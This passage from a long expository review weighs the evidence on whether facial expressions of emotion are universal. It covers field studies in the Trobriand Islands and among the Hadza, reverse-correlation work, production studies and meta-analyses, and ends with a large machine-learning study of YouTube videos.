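Sorting shows which faces people group together but reveals little about what they think each one means. Crivelli, Russell and colleagues (2016), in *The fear gasping face as a threat display in a Melanesian society*, tested this on the Trobriand Islands of Papua New Guinea. They used a choice-from-array task that gave participants more ways than usual to avoid choosing a face. The 72 adolescents, aged 9 to 15, looked at six faces and could point to one, pick a card meaning that the right face was missing, or say they did not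 know. Half looked for someone who felt a particular emotion, and the other half looked for someone with a social aim, such as threatening or submitting, which is the kind of message faces carry according to the behavioural ecology view.

Everyone in the emotion group matched the smile to happiness. For sadness, 53 per cent chose the pout, and for disgust, 22 per cent chose the wrinkled nose. For anger, only 6 per cent chose the scowl, while 56 per cent chose the wide-eyed, open-mouthed gasping face, the prototype expression of fear. In the other group, 69 per cent picked the gasping face as the threat, and 11 per cent picked it as the sign of submission.

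The researchers had not expected this, so they tested it again with new participants and a different model. They showed four faces to 58 Trobriand and 58 Spanish adolescents and asked which person was about to attack. Among the Trobrianders, 78 per cent chose the gasping face and 16 per cent the scowl. The Spaniards most often chose the scowl, at 47 per cent. This second test used no emotion words, so a poor translation of "anger" or "fear" cannot explain its result.

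The gasping face was also the Trobrianders' most common choice for fear, at 39 per cent, so they seem to connect it with both frightened and threatening people. Crivelli and colleagues point to the wide-eyed stare in Maori posture dances, and to an experiment in which Western observers read a gasping face as a threat when the situation gave the person reason to be angry. The study does not clearly favour the behavioural ecology view. Participants matched smiling, pouting and gasping faces to the expected emotion more often than to the expected social aim. Only for the wrinkled nose did they choose the social aim, rejection, more often than the emotion, disgust.

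All the faces in the first experiment were still photographs of white people, which may have lowered the scores. In 2017 the same team used photographs of Fore people, who also live in Papua New Guinea, making spontaneous expressions. Trobriand adolescents largely agreed with Americans about how pleasant and how aroused the people in the photographs looked, but not about which emotions they were feeling.

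The psychologist Disa Sauter had a different worry, that the Trobriand findings may not be consistent from one paper to the next (Suttie, 2017). The other paper, *Reading emotions from faces in two indigenous societies* (Crivelli, Jarillo and colleagues, 2016), compared 68 Trobriand children and adolescents with 113 Spanish ones. The team says that its results from different islands agree, at least on the gasping face.

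### Free answers from the Hadza

The Hadza hunter-gatherers, who also took part in the experiment with invented sounds, live in northern Tanzania, about 50 kilometres from Olduvai Gorge, where some of the oldest traces of human ancestors were found. They are a modern people, but their way of life is closer than that of the Himba or the Trobrianders to the conditions in which expressions supposedly evolved. When Gendron and colleagues visited in 2016, fewer than about 150 adults were available for research, and pressure on Hadza land was growing, so few teams will be able to repeat the work.

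In the first study, 43 Hadza and 45 American adults each saw six photographs, one for each of the classic emotions, and said what the person was feeling. The Hadza answered in Hadzane or Swahili. On average, the Hadza gave the expected emotion or a synonym 24 per cent of the time, and the Americans 73 per cent. The 17 Hadza with no schooling and little Swahili scored about the same as the rest, at 25 per cent.

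| Face and expected answer | Hadza (%) | United States (%) | Other common Hadza answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scowl: anger | 67 | 69 | Grumbling or sulking, 24 |
| Smile: happiness | 44 | 78 | Laughing or smiling, 58 |
| Wide eyes: surprise | 15 | 76 | Happiness, 15; anger, 12 |
| Pout: sadness | 12 | 76 | Crying, 42; anger, 26 |
| Wide-eyed gasp: fear | 7 | 67 | Anger, 21 |
| Wrinkled nose: disgust | 0 | 69 | Anger, 17; crying, 17 |

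The average hides the fact that the Hadza called the scowl angry about as often as the Americans did. However, they used the same word, *ofa-*, for many of the other faces. The unbiased hit rate, which corrects for an overused word, lowers the Hadza score for anger from 67 to about 31 per cent and the American score only from 69 to 67. Random use of the word would give the Hadza about 4 per cent, so they do connect scowls with anger, but much less exclusively than the Americans do. One possible reason is that *ofa-* has to cover more, since Gendron and colleagues counted only 21 clear terms for mental states in a Hadzane dictionary, while English has hundreds for emotions alone. Another possible reason is that angry people in Hadza society make a wider range of faces.

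The scoring is also open to dispute. About half of the Hadza answers mentioned an action, compared with 6 per cent of the American ones, even though the question was about feelings. Someone who said that the pouting person was crying got no credit for sadness. Gendron and colleagues defend this by arguing that naming an action does not show that a person has inferred a feeling. Hadza participants also described the face with the wrinkled nose as crying. More lenient scoring could raise the result for sadness considerably, but not the results for disgust or fear. Of the 41 participants with usable answers, none named disgust and three named fear.

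The team also assumed that guessing would score one in six, which is high when people can give any answer. By that standard, the 15 per cent for surprise is no better than chance. Yet the Hadza said "surprised" only eleven times, and only about the two wide-eyed faces. This suggests some knowledge of the expression, though five of those answers were for the fear pose. There was only one photograph per emotion, so an unusual pose could also have distorted any row of the table.

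### Two photographs and a story

In the second study, Gendron and colleagues returned to the method Ekman had used with the Fore, but controlled which photographs appeared as wrong answers. Participants heard a short story that named an emotion and then chose between two photographs. The story came through headphones, so neither the experimenter nor the translator could give away the answer. The analysis covered 48 Hadza, 31 of whom had also done the first study, and 48 Americans. The table shows the estimated probability of choosing the expected face, where guessing gives 50 per cent.

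| How the two faces differed | Hadza (%) | United States (%) |
|---|---|---|
| In pleasantness and arousal | 80 | 90 |
| In pleasantness only | 77 | 87 |
| In arousal only | 62 | 83 |
| In neither | 64 | 87 |

The Hadza did nearly as well as the Americans when one face looked pleasant and the other unpleasant. Their scores fell sharply when they could not use that difference, while the American scores barely changed. This supports Russell's suspicion that some of the agreement in earlier experiments came from participants telling pleasant feelings from unpleasant ones.

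The last row is the fairest test of whether people see particular emotions, because scowls, gasps and wrinkled noses are all unpleasant and high in arousal. The Hadza chose the expected face 72 per cent of the time for fear, 61 per cent for anger and 59 per cent for disgust, though the disgust score was not reliably above chance. When the analysis accounted for schooling and knowledge of Swahili, only the fear score stayed above chance, at 65 per cent.

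Gendron and colleagues give the fear result little weight because hardly anyone had said "fear" in the first study, and other small-scale societies had not shown the same pattern. The first reason is weak, since people can often match a word they would not have come up with themselves. But someone facing the danger in the story would need to keep watching it, so a participant could have picked the wide-eyed face for what the eyes were doing rather than for the emotion. Hadza who had been to school also chose that face more often, which suggests that learning plays some part.

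### Counting the studies

Results across studies also seem to depend on the method. Gendron and colleagues count three papers from 1969 to 1971 that tested four small-scale societies, all using choice-from-array. From 2008 onwards, there were eleven more experiments in six societies. Four supported universality, three of them using choice-from-array. The other seven used several methods and found considerable variation.

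This count is less decisive than it looks. Judging by their titles, three of the four supporting papers were about recognising emotion from the voice, including one by Cordaro and colleagues in a remote village in Bhutan. In one of the three, participants matched voices to photographs of faces, but only the fourth paper, on pride, was mainly about visual cues. The contrary results all came from two teams. *Four Misconceptions About Nonverbal Communication* calls the teams independent, which is fair for their data, but their members have since written together against universality. Studies by researchers with no stake in the dispute would add more than further work by either side.

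The method behind some of the early results is uncertain. In 1975, Ekman's colleague Sorenson published figures for the Sadong of Borneo that match those in their joint 1969 paper, including the pattern of errors. Sorenson wrote that people had labelled the faces freely, but the 1969 paper describes a choice from a list of words, and Ekman later said that he had not used free labelling. The matching figures therefore cannot be counted as separate results from two methods.

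Translation adds a problem that larger samples would not solve. The Hadza team found no Hadzane word for some emotions and had to use Swahili, and a few of the free answers could not be reliably translated. The Himba study's interpreter had previously worked on research supporting universality, which makes a bias against universality less likely. The Trobriand researchers spoke the local language themselves. *A Multidisciplinary Approach to Research in Small-Scale Societies*, a guide to fieldwork, recommends also taking a full part in daily life over a long period. It argues that researchers who do this understand what they observe much better than those who rarely take part.

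### Ekman and Keltner's answer

Barrett argued against universality in The New York Times in February 2014. Ekman and Keltner replied with *Darwin’s Claim of Universals in Facial Expression Not Challenged*, published on Ekman's website, which also sells training tools. They wrote that the dispute belonged in scientific journals and that Darwin had claimed universality only for a specific set of expressions. They also cited nearly 200 replications in which people in very different cultures had matched faces to listed words. But repeating an experiment cannot remove a bias built into its method. Ekman and Keltner accepted that Barrett was right to ask what people say without a list.

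Ekman and Keltner answered with a study that Keltner and Jonathan Haidt had published in 1999, which compared how people in the United States and rural India described faces in their own words. They called its support for universality "clear-cut" and said that it extended to embarrassment. This is the most relevant evidence on their side, because the study used an open method outside the West. Its title is more cautious, saying that open-ended methods find "More Expressions and a Gradient of Recognition". A gradient means that people recognise some expressions better than others, which is a weaker claim than that they recognise the whole set. Rural Indians were also less isolated from outside influences than the Himba or the Hadza, so it is harder to rule out that they learned what the expressions mean through outside contact.

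Ekman and Keltner also accused Barrett of overlooking the difference between faces that researchers select on theoretical grounds and faces in general. That objection is weak against the Himba and Hadza studies, because both used posed expressions of the standard emotions, and large numbers of Americans had confirmed that nearly all the photographs showed the intended emotion. Ekman and Keltner also cite more than a hundred studies of spontaneous expressions, but these concern how faces move, not how observers interpret them.

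In 2008, Jessica Tracy and Richard Robins found further evidence for universality when 39 adults in Burkina Faso recognised the expression of pride. Suttie quotes Tracy's view that, after so many similar results, "there is something universal about emotion expression". Pride involves posture as well as the face, so the result supports the broader, revised form of basic emotion theory. However, participants chose from a set of answers, so the test was not open. Gendron and colleagues add that the participants lived within walking distance of a town.

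Cordaro and colleagues (2018) reversed the task and asked people to make the faces. University students in China, India, Japan, South Korea and the United States heard 22 short stories and posed the expression they thought they would show. The researchers found patterns common to all five countries, along with local variations. In *Context Reconsidered*, Lisa Feldman Barrett (2022) points out that the stories named the emotion, as in "you are very angry about it". The poses show that students in five countries share ideas about what an angry face looks like. They may have inherited those ideas or picked them up from films and emojis.

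### Letting observers build the face

All of these recognition experiments began with expressions that researchers had chosen. In *Internal Representations Reveal Cultural Diversity in Expectations of Facial Expressions of Emotion*, Jack, Caldara and Schyns (2011) used reverse correlation to find out which expressions observers had in mind. On every trial they showed the same neutral face, an average of eight people's faces, covered with a new pattern of random grey dots. The dots sometimes made the mouth seem to droop or the eyes look wider. Observers said which of the six emotions they saw, or that they did not know.

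Each observer did this 12,000 times. The researchers then collected all the dot patterns that had led a given person to answer "sad", averaged them and added the result to the neutral face:

image of sadness = neutral face + average of the patterns called "sad"

Dots that didn't affect the answer cancel out over thousands of trials, leaving whatever made the face look sad to that person, such as dark pixels at the corners of the mouth.

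The observers were 15 Westerners, nearly all European, and 15 Chinese people who had been in Britain for an average of less than two months. Western images mostly featured the eyebrows and mouth, and Chinese images the eyes. Nine of the 90 Chinese images and two of the 90 Western ones also showed the eyes looking to one side, up or down. Jack and colleagues later showed ten people from each group their own six images. The Westerners named all of theirs as expected and the Chinese participants named 88 per cent of theirs, so the images evidently captured something stable. But neither group tried to read the other's images, so the test can't show how often the differences would cause a misunderstanding.

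Jack's team then replaced the dots with moving faces. The University of Glasgow's *Darwin was wrong* describes a computer platform that the researchers built from scans of people who could move individual facial muscles. *Universality of facial expressions of emotion challenged* (Bownds, 2012) reprints the main findings. Westerners largely agreed on a distinct set of facial movements for each of the six emotions. East Asian observers did not, and they judged an emotion's intensity by movements of the eyes. The researchers concluded that they had refuted universality.

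Sauter and her colleague Frank Eisner disputed this in a letter. Jack, Garrod and colleagues (2013) maintained in the subtitle of *Reply to Sauter and Eisner* that "differences outweigh commonalities". Which seem greater depends on the standard used. Discover's *Emotions are Still Universal* had already objected to an earlier experiment by Jack's team, noting that East Asian observers had scored 58 per cent, far above the 14 per cent expected from guessing. In *Effect of observer’s cultural background and masking condition of target face* (2024), Western and East Asian observers gave the same answer for about 75 per cent of uncovered faces. Faces that Westerners saw as afraid often looked surprised to East Asians, and Ekman had found the same confusion among the Fore.

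Jack's team has also looked for what the two cultures have in common. It modelled expressions of more than 60 emotions in Western Europe and East Asia, and its 2016 paper "Four not six" proposed a smaller set of shared expressive patterns. A 2026 review, *Data-driven psychophysical methods to diversify SIAs and address bias*, treats this work as a better starting point for designing expressive computer characters than six universal faces. The reverse-correlation studies are therefore evidence against the classic list, but they do not imply that every culture has a wholly different set of signals. They also provide little evidence about isolated societies, since both groups of observers lived in large, literate ones.

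### What different methods agree on

People respond to smiles consistently, whichever method researchers use. The Himba sorted smiles into piles of their own, the Trobrianders always matched them to happiness, and most Hadza described the smiling person as happy, laughing or smiling. But the smile was the only clearly pleasant expression in each of the three sets of photographs, so people may have recognized only that the person felt good, as with the Fore.

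The most consistent finding is that people distinguish pleasant from unpleasant faces, as Russell's minimal universality predicts. Wide eyes also stand out, but people attach different meanings to them. People in the small-scale societies agree least about disgust, even though it was among the emotions that people in literate countries agreed on most readily when given a word list.

The results for the scowl are harder to interpret. Two-thirds of the Hadza called it angry without a list of words to choose from, while only 6 per cent of Trobrianders chose it for anger from an array of faces. So open methods do not always produce less agreement than closed ones, and small-scale societies do not all read faces the same way. The comparison is rough, because the Trobrianders could choose another face that seemed angrier to them, but the results fit poorly with both a universal anger expression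 and the idea that agreement comes mainly from supplying words.

### The same face in a different setting

Barrett holds that observers always read a face in context, and that a list of emotion words is one of many kinds of context, influencing the answer much as a scene would. Some experiments with Americans support this. Gendron and colleagues report that students become worse at perceiving emotions in faces when researchers temporarily make the relevant emotion concepts harder to call to mind.

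Bodies and scenes can have a more dramatic effect. Barrett uses a photograph of the tennis player Serena Williams with her eyes screwed shut and her mouth wide open. When the photograph is cropped to her face, she looks terrified, but she had just beaten her sister Venus at the 2008 US Open. The example shows that such a mistake is possible, but one well-chosen photograph can't show how common it is.

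Hillel Aviezer and colleagues tested the effect in 2008 by putting the same face on different bodies. A face with a wrinkled nose, which people normally read as disgusted, tended to look angry on a body with clenched fists. The body influenced judgments most when the face resembled the expression people would expect with it, so observers were still taking the face into account.

Basic emotion theorists can reasonably reply that the revised theory treats posture as part of the expression, so Aviezer's pictures contain two conflicting signals, and one would be expected to override the other sometimes. The pictures were also composites, and people may seldom combine a disgusted face with an angry body in real life. Still, the experiments rule out the idea that a prototype face has a fixed meaning that observers will recognize in any setting.

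In 2012 Aviezer's team avoided posed faces by using photographs of professional tennis players who had just won or lost an important point. Observers who saw only the faces could not reliably tell winners from losers, even though the difference between pleasant and unpleasant feelings had been the most dependable result in the cross-cultural work. They could tell from the bodies alone, and when the researchers put a winner's face on a loser's body, people judged the feeling by the body. Faces may be this hard to read only when feelings are extremely intense, since the Trobriand adolescents had rated spontaneous Fore expressions for pleasantness much as Americans did.

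## Studies of what faces do when people feel an emotion

The tennis players in Aviezer's photographs had just won or lost a point, whereas most recognition experiments use posed faces. Software that supposedly detects feelings has to infer them from real faces. Production studies test the link between feelings and faces directly by recording people's faces while they are, as far as anyone can tell, angry, afraid or happy.

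### Producing an emotion and checking that it is there

Researchers usually try to cause a particular emotion by showing participants a photograph, a short film clip or a sentence about an event, such as the death of a cousin. They film the participants' faces, ask them how they felt and calculate how closely the facial movements follow the emotion. Barrett and colleagues object that the chosen events are nearly always the most typical causes of an emotion, presented without context, which leaves little room for the same emotion to look different in different situations. Keltner and Cordaro think that laboratory events are too unlike the usual causes of fear and anger to be a fair test of the full expressions.

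Electromyography is the most sensitive way to measure facial movement. Electrodes on the skin detect muscle contractions, including some too small to see, but people tolerate only a few electrodes at a time. Barrett and colleagues found 123 articles that used the method. Most measured one to six muscles, and none recorded natural facial movement in everyday life. Researchers therefore rely mainly on video and trained FACS coders.

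Knowing what participants felt is much harder, because no bodily measure can identify an emotion and every way of judging it has a weakness. Researchers can't be sure that a situation causes the emotion they intend, since an electric shock may irritate people or make them curious instead of frightening them. Participants' own reports depend on memory and on finding the right words for their feelings, which some people cannot do. Observers who judge the emotion are often looking at the same face that the study is supposed to test.

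Whether smiles appear to match a person's mood can depend on who rates the mood. *Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference* (Scherer, Ellgring and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier study of 110 passengers who had just reported lost luggage at a large airport. The passengers rated their own mood, as did the agents who handled their claims, and judges later rated video clips of 40 of them. FACS coders used Ekman and Friesen's criteria to separate "felt" smiles from "false" ones. Felt smiles were closely associated with the good humour that agents and judges perceived, but only weakly with the good humour that passengers reported. The observers' ratings are a poorer guide to the passengers' mood, because the smiles themselves would have influenced those ratings.

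Infants can't report their emotions, so researchers have to infer them from the situation. In a 1983 experiment, a team gave seven-month-olds a biscuit, then took it away and put it out of reach but in view. The infants scowled, and the researchers called this an expression of anger. Years later, some of the same researchers concluded that these facial movements accompanied distress in general.

### Smiles with and without an audience

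In a study Ekman and Friesen published in 1972, a hidden camera recorded 25 students in Japan and 25 in the United States as they watched unpleasant films, including scenes of surgery. Students watching alone made much the same faces in both countries. When an interviewer sat with them during a further showing, the Japanese students smiled more than the Americans and showed less negative emotion. Ekman took this as support for both parts of his theory, the universal expressions and the display rules that lead people to hide them.

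Fridlund objected that the Japanese students' smiles need not have been hiding anything. The interviewer was talking to them, so they may have been responding to the new situation with ordinary politeness. The similar faces in the private showing are also weaker evidence for universality than they appear. Both groups were students in industrial countries, and two groups can react alike without either producing the prototypes.

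Fridlund also doubted that people who are alone are free of social influence, and tested this in 1991 with a pleasant film. Some participants watched it with a friend. Others watched alone, believing that a friend was watching the same film elsewhere or was busy with another task, and the rest simply watched alone. Electrodes over the cheek recorded more smiling when participants believed that a friend was watching too, even in another room. Their reported happiness did not follow the same pattern. But when Ursula Hess and colleagues (1995) varied both the company and how funny the films were, smiling depended on both.

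Smiles outside the laboratory also depend on company. Robert Kraut and Robert Johnston (1979) recorded bowlers' faces over 1,793 balls. The bowlers often smiled while looking at or talking to other people, but not necessarily after a strike or a spare. In a further sample of 166 balls, they rarely smiled while facing the pins but often did while facing their friends. A good ball presumably pleases bowlers before they turn round, so pleasure alone does not seem to produce the smile. Ice-hockey fans, however, smiled both when they were socially involved and when the game went well for their team.

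José-Miguel Fernández-Dols and María-Angeles Ruiz-Belda (1995) studied 22 gold medallists at the 1992 Olympics. The winners smiled when they stood on the podium facing the audience, but not while they waited behind it or when they turned towards the flags. Barrett and colleagues presume that the athletes were still very happy at those moments. A basic emotion theorist could answer that a display rule kept their faces still because an anthem calls for solemnity, but that explains the wait behind the podium less well.

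In two later studies of judo fighters, the winners reported how happy they were. Only 8 of 55 winners in one study, and 25 of 119 in the other, produced a Duchenne smile, which raises the cheeks as well as the corners of the lips. Interacting with the audience predicted these smiles better than reported happiness did.

Many researchers have regarded the Duchenne smile as the sign of real happiness because they thought it hard to fake, but people can produce it on purpose when they are not happy. A group of psychologists argued in 2021 that it reliably signals positive emotion. In *More What Duchenne Smiles Do, Less What They Express*, critics reviewed the studies the group had cited and judged most of that evidence inconclusive, irrelevant, incomplete or misread. They also wrote that no single study clearly supports the idea that these smiles serve only to indicate good feeling. That is a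 demanding standard, since people who sometimes use the smile to greet a friend could still show it more often when they are happy. But software that scores happiness from smiles would have rated the medallists as happy on the podium and not a minute earlier.

### Blind athletes, infants and the missing societies

To test whether people learn facial expressions by watching others, David Matsumoto and the photographer Bob Willingham compared blind and sighted judo athletes in a study published in 2009. They used more than 4,800 photographs of athletes from 23 countries, taken at the 2004 Olympic and Paralympic Games. Athletes blind from birth, athletes who had lost their sight later and sighted athletes did not differ in individual facial actions or in the emotional expressions these formed, though the blind athletes moved their heads and eyes more. In all three groups, winners' faces differed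 from losers' faces. At the medal ceremony, 85 per cent of the silver medallists, who had just lost their final, smiled with only the mouth.

Matsumoto and Willingham concluded that people do not need to see expressions to make them. Barrett and colleagues reply that blind people can learn about expressions from conversation, books and direct instruction. Other results they report make this reply less convincing. Sighted participants were better than blind ones at posing the expected expressions of unpleasant emotions, but the two groups moved their faces in similar ways when they were not posing. If blind people had learned both posed and spontaneous expressions from verbal descriptions, it is hard to see why only the posed ones would be worse.

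But blind and sighted people can make similar faces without either group making the prototypes. Barrett and colleagues draw on a 2018 survey of 21 studies of people born blind. The eight oldest relied largely on the researchers' impressions. In the 13 published from 1980 onwards, which used video and formal coding, both blind and sighted people produced the predicted expressions with weak reliability or none. The judo study also took the athletes' emotions from the result of the match instead of measuring how each one felt. It is good evidence that some spontaneous facial movement develops without sight, but weaker evidence that this movement reveals a particular emotion.

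Infants offer a different test because they cannot follow display rules. In a study of about 150 one-year-olds, researchers held an infant's arm still to cause anger. The predicted angry face appeared in 24 per cent of the infants, while 54 per cent made the face for surprise and 25 per cent the face for joy. When a masked stranger approached, 13 per cent made the predicted face for fear and 37 per cent the face for joy. In another experiment, 11-month-olds in the United States, China and Japan had their arms restrained or saw a growling toy gorilla. Observers could tell from the infants' bodies whether they were angry or afraid, but the infants' faces moved in the same way in both situations.

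These results would be strong evidence against the idea that expressions are complete at birth, but they are weaker evidence against the idea that expressions mature later, as walking does. Infant faces also differ from adult ones, and one analysis found that only 3 of 19 expressions proposed for infants' negative emotions matched the adult versions. Nikolic (2026), introducing a journal issue on how people and other animals produce expressions, concludes that the ability depends on both maturation and social learning. Older children do not fit the theory much better. When researchers filmed families at home for four days, children in situations likely to cause anger raised their voices 42 per cent of the time, whined 21 per cent and scowled 16 per cent, perhaps because parents can ignore a scowl more easily than a whine.

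In a 2026 study in *Communications Psychology*, Katie Hoemann, Jeffrey Girard and colleagues used monthly, hour-long home recordings to examine how often infants aged 6 to 17 months see the prototypes on other people's faces. KU News' *Babies rarely see exaggerated facial expressions used in emotion research* reports that the infants rarely saw a full face, and that exact matches to the proposed expressions were also rare. The happy face was the most common, but it appeared for only 12 per cent of the time that a full face was in view. *Longitudinal associations between parental mental health and the duration of visual attention* describes another set of home recordings, from a UK birth cohort. The most frequent code for facial expression was "face not visible", and sad or disgusted faces were rare in both infants and caregivers.

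The 12 per cent is a share of all full-face time, not of happy moments, so it does not measure how reliably caregivers show the expression when they are happy. It may not be low, since a complete happy prototype for seven minutes in every hour of face-to-face contact is a lot of smiling. The result is more informative about the photographs that psychologists show to infants, most of which depict expressions that infants seldom see at home.

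The strongest test of the claim that people everywhere make the same faces when they feel the same emotion would be to measure spontaneous facial movements in small-scale societies during emotional events. Barrett and colleagues could not find a single study that had done this systematically. Ekman photographed the Fore in daily life and saw the predicted expressions, but he decided which emotion each photograph showed from what he knew of the situation. The Austrian ethologist Irenäus Eibl-Eibesfeldt recorded spontaneous behaviour in many societies, also without systematic coding. He described Samoans and several other peoples quickly raising their eyebrows to greet, thank, flirt or say yes, although the same movement is part of the prototypes for fear and surprise.

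### Actors with a story to play

People know what the prototypical expressions look like even if they seldom make them. When researchers asked students in Canada and Gabon to pose emotions so that their friends would understand, the poses for anger, fear and surprise matched the prototypes moderately or strongly. Cordaro's five-country study of posed faces gave similar results. Barrett and colleagues found that poses matched the prototypes much more closely than spontaneous movements did. They suggest that posing reveals what people believe about expressions. Different brain circuits may also control deliberate and spontaneous movement, so the difference does not prove that the beliefs are mistaken.

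Professional actors fall somewhere in between, since they may not feel the emotion but earn their living by being believable. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues (2021) analysed 604 photographs of 155 actors from two books by the photographer Howard Schatz. Schatz had given the actors detailed scenes to play. In one, a biker leaves a bar just as someone backs a Porsche into his Harley. A separate group of 839 people read the scenes without seeing the photographs and rated how strongly each scene evoked 13 emotions, with about 40 people rating each scene. The researchers assigned every scene to the emotion with the highest typical rating. They found that the available software systematically miscoded some action units, so three FACS experts coded the faces by hand.

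The researchers then scored how far each face overlapped with the prototype for its scene:

match = 2 × (action units in both) / (units in the face + units in the prototype)

An actor playing anger might lower the brows, tighten the eyelids, part the lips and drop the jaw (action units 4+7+25+26). One version of the anger prototype is 4+5+7+23. Each has four units and they share two, so the match is 4/8, or 0.5. Le Mau and colleagues call scores from 0.4 to 0.7 moderate, so a face could count as a moderate match with half the prototype missing.

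Even so, the typical score was below 0.4 for most emotions. It was 0.44 for fear and surprise and 0.50 for happiness. Awe scored 0.63, but that was based on only two photographs. Actors scowled in about 30 per cent of the anger scenes, and half of the scowls came from scenes that evoked something else. Since 128 of the 604 scenes were about anger, that works out to scowls in roughly 8 per cent of the others.

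Faces matched the predicted expressions no better in the 444 most intense scenes, although a defender of basic emotion theory might expect stronger emotion to bring out the prototypes. Within this set, the predicted expressions also appeared more often in scenes about other emotions. The intense scenes tended to evoke several emotions at once, so some of the scowls that seemed misplaced may have expressed a trace of anger.

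Le Mau and colleagues also had a computer group the scenes by their whole pattern of ratings, and kept the grouping with the most similar faces within each group. It had 80 groups, of which 34 had at least moderately consistent faces. The faces in one of these resembled the fear prototype and those in another a blend of fear and surprise, while the rest resembled no classic expression. The researchers think that facial expressions depend more on the details of a situation than on whether it fits a word such as "anger". Constructionists predict this kind of structured variation, but the evidence is weak. Ten of the twelve most consistent groups contained only two to four photographs, and because the researchers chose the grouping with the most similar faces, some of the similarity is probably due to chance.

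Scherer and colleagues reached a more favourable result with 20 professional actors recruited in Munich. Each actor received an emotion word and a typical situation, tried to feel the emotion, and produced a short outburst on camera while saying "aah". The actors used many of the predicted action units, but the predictions came from appraisal theory and were broad, allowing 14 different units for fear. Naming the emotion probably also pushed the actors towards its familiar face, whereas only some of Schatz's scenes contained an emotion word. In both studies, actors' faces were far from random, but neither study shows how people look when nobody has asked them to perform.

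### One body of data, two conclusions

Juan Durán and José-Miguel Fernández-Dols have pooled the results of the production studies in a series of meta-analyses. Barrett and colleagues used a 2018 version covering 76 studies and 4,487 participants. *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (2021), a later version, separated complete expressions from partial ones. Both versions report how often the predicted face appears when the emotion is present (co-occurrence) and whether stronger emotion comes with a stronger expression (correlation).

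| Analysis | Measure | Average across six emotions |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Co-occurrence | 0.22 (from 0.11 to 0.35) |
| 2018 | Correlation | 0.31 (from 0.06 to 0.45) |
| 2021 | Co-occurrence, full expressions only | 0.13 |
| 2021 | Co-occurrence, full and partial expressions | 0.23 |
| 2021 | Correlation | 0.30 |

By these figures, a program that recognized an emotion only from the complete prototype would miss it about seven times in eight. Durán and Fernández-Dols conclude that the six classic emotions do not reliably come with their predicted facial signals. The results also varied between samples, which they take as a sign that expressions need a more complex explanation.

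Zachary Witkower, Nicholas Rule and Jessica Tracy drew the opposite conclusion from the same numbers in *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023). They calculate that the link between emotion and facial expression is up to 50 per cent larger than a typical finding in social psychology, and larger than 76 per cent of the results of earlier meta-analyses on personality and social behaviour.

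The two sides judge the evidence by different standards. Durán and Fernández-Dols ask whether facial expressions work as signals, which should appear most of the time when the emotion does. Witkower and colleagues ask whether emotion and expression are related, and how strongly by the normal standards of their field. A correlation of 0.30 is respectable by those standards, but it means that differences in reported emotion account for only about 9 per cent of the differences in facial movement (0.30 squared). That leaves a lot of room for error in judging any one person.

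They also disagree about which studies to count. Witkower and colleagues object that the main analyses left out studies that compare the same person at different moments. The objection is fair because people differ in how expressive they are. A reserved person may barely smile when delighted, while a livelier one grins at a mild joke, so comparing the two hides any link between feeling and face within each person. Errors in self-reports and in coding would also make the measured correlation lower than the true one.

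Another objection is that studies of "amusement" should have counted as studies of happiness. Including them would have raised the average. But in the 2019 list of expressions that Tracy helped to write, amusement and happiness have the same five facial action units and differ only in a movement of the head. If both emotions produce the same face, an observer cannot tell from the face which of them is present.

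Keltner and Cordaro wrote in 2015 that the predicted muscle movements tend to correlate with people's reports of emotion at .25 to .40, which they called a weak relationship. Nobody in this exchange disputes the rough size of the correlation.

In their 2019 review, Barrett and colleagues rated the reliability of spontaneous expressions in adults as weak, both in the laboratory and outside it. They rated specificity as unknown, because most studies do not report how often the same face appears without the emotion. They accepted that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but concluded that the proposed expressions are not reliable or specific enough to justify inferring a person's emotion from them. The five reviewers came from different theoretical traditions, so their conclusion carries more weight than it would from constructionists alone.

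People often cite the review for the figure that angry people scowl about 35 per cent of the time. The closest figure in its account of the meta-analysis is the top of the 11 to 35 per cent range, which covers all six emotions, not just anger. The highest value may be for disgust, which had the strongest link between emotion and face in the 2021 analysis. Le Mau's team, which included Barrett, cites the same review for a rate of about 30 per cent, and Barrett gave The Times an average of about a quarter. All three figures count as weak reliability, so it matters little to the scientific argument which one is used.

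### Working back from a scowl to anger

The earlier calculation of how often a scowl means anger used a reliability of 25 per cent. Suppose instead that 35 per cent of angry moments show a scowl, that 10 per cent of other moments do too, and that a person is angry in 5 per cent of all moments. The last two numbers are assumptions, chosen for illustration. Bayes' rule then gives

P(anger | scowl) = (0.35 × 0.05) / (0.35 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95) ≈ 0.16.

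Suppose a person is angry in 100 of 2,000 moments and scowls in 35 of those 100. The person also scowls in 190 of the other 1,900 moments. Only 35 of the 225 scowls, or about 16 per cent, come from anger. A program that reported anger at every scowl would be wrong about five times in six, even if it detected every scowl perfectly. If the person scowled in 70 per cent of angry moments instead of 35 per cent, the share of scowls that come from anger would rise only to 27 per cent.

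The assumed 10 per cent is close to the 8 per cent implied by Le Mau's photographs, but the actors in those photographs were all playing dramatic scenes. People also scowl at bright light and small print, and no production study has measured how often they do so over an ordinary day.

The share of angry moments makes more difference. If customers at a complaints desk were angry half the time and the other two numbers stayed the same, 78 per cent of scowls would come from anger. The same software could therefore look accurate in a trial with many angry people but give mostly false alarms in an office or a classroom. In both settings it would miss 65 of every 100 angry moments, because the person would not be scowling.

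## Machine learning as evidence on universality

The calculation above uses an assumed figure for how often people scowl in ordinary life, because human coders work too slowly to measure it. A neural network is a program that learns a task from examples, so once people have labelled the faces in some videos, it can quickly label the faces in millions more. Researchers on both sides have hoped that this would settle the dispute.

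### Six million videos

*Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (Cowen and Keltner, 2020) is the largest study in favour of shared expressions. Cowen, Keltner and four Google researchers analysed six million public videos from 144 countries, grouped into 12 regions, to test whether people around the world make similar faces in similar situations.

English-speaking raters in India supplied the labels, making 273,599 ratings of 186,744 YouTube clips, according to Scientific American's *A Smile at a Wedding and a Cheer at a Soccer Game*. Each clip lasted one to three seconds. Cowen and Prasad (2021) explain in *Understanding Contextual Facial Expressions Across the Globe* that the raters watched one highlighted face per clip and marked any of 28 expressions they saw. The raters had no training, examples or definitions, because the team wanted to know how an average person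 would see the face. The network learned to predict these labels from the face and its movement. The team then focused on the 16 expressions the network labelled best, including amusement, awe, pain and triumph.

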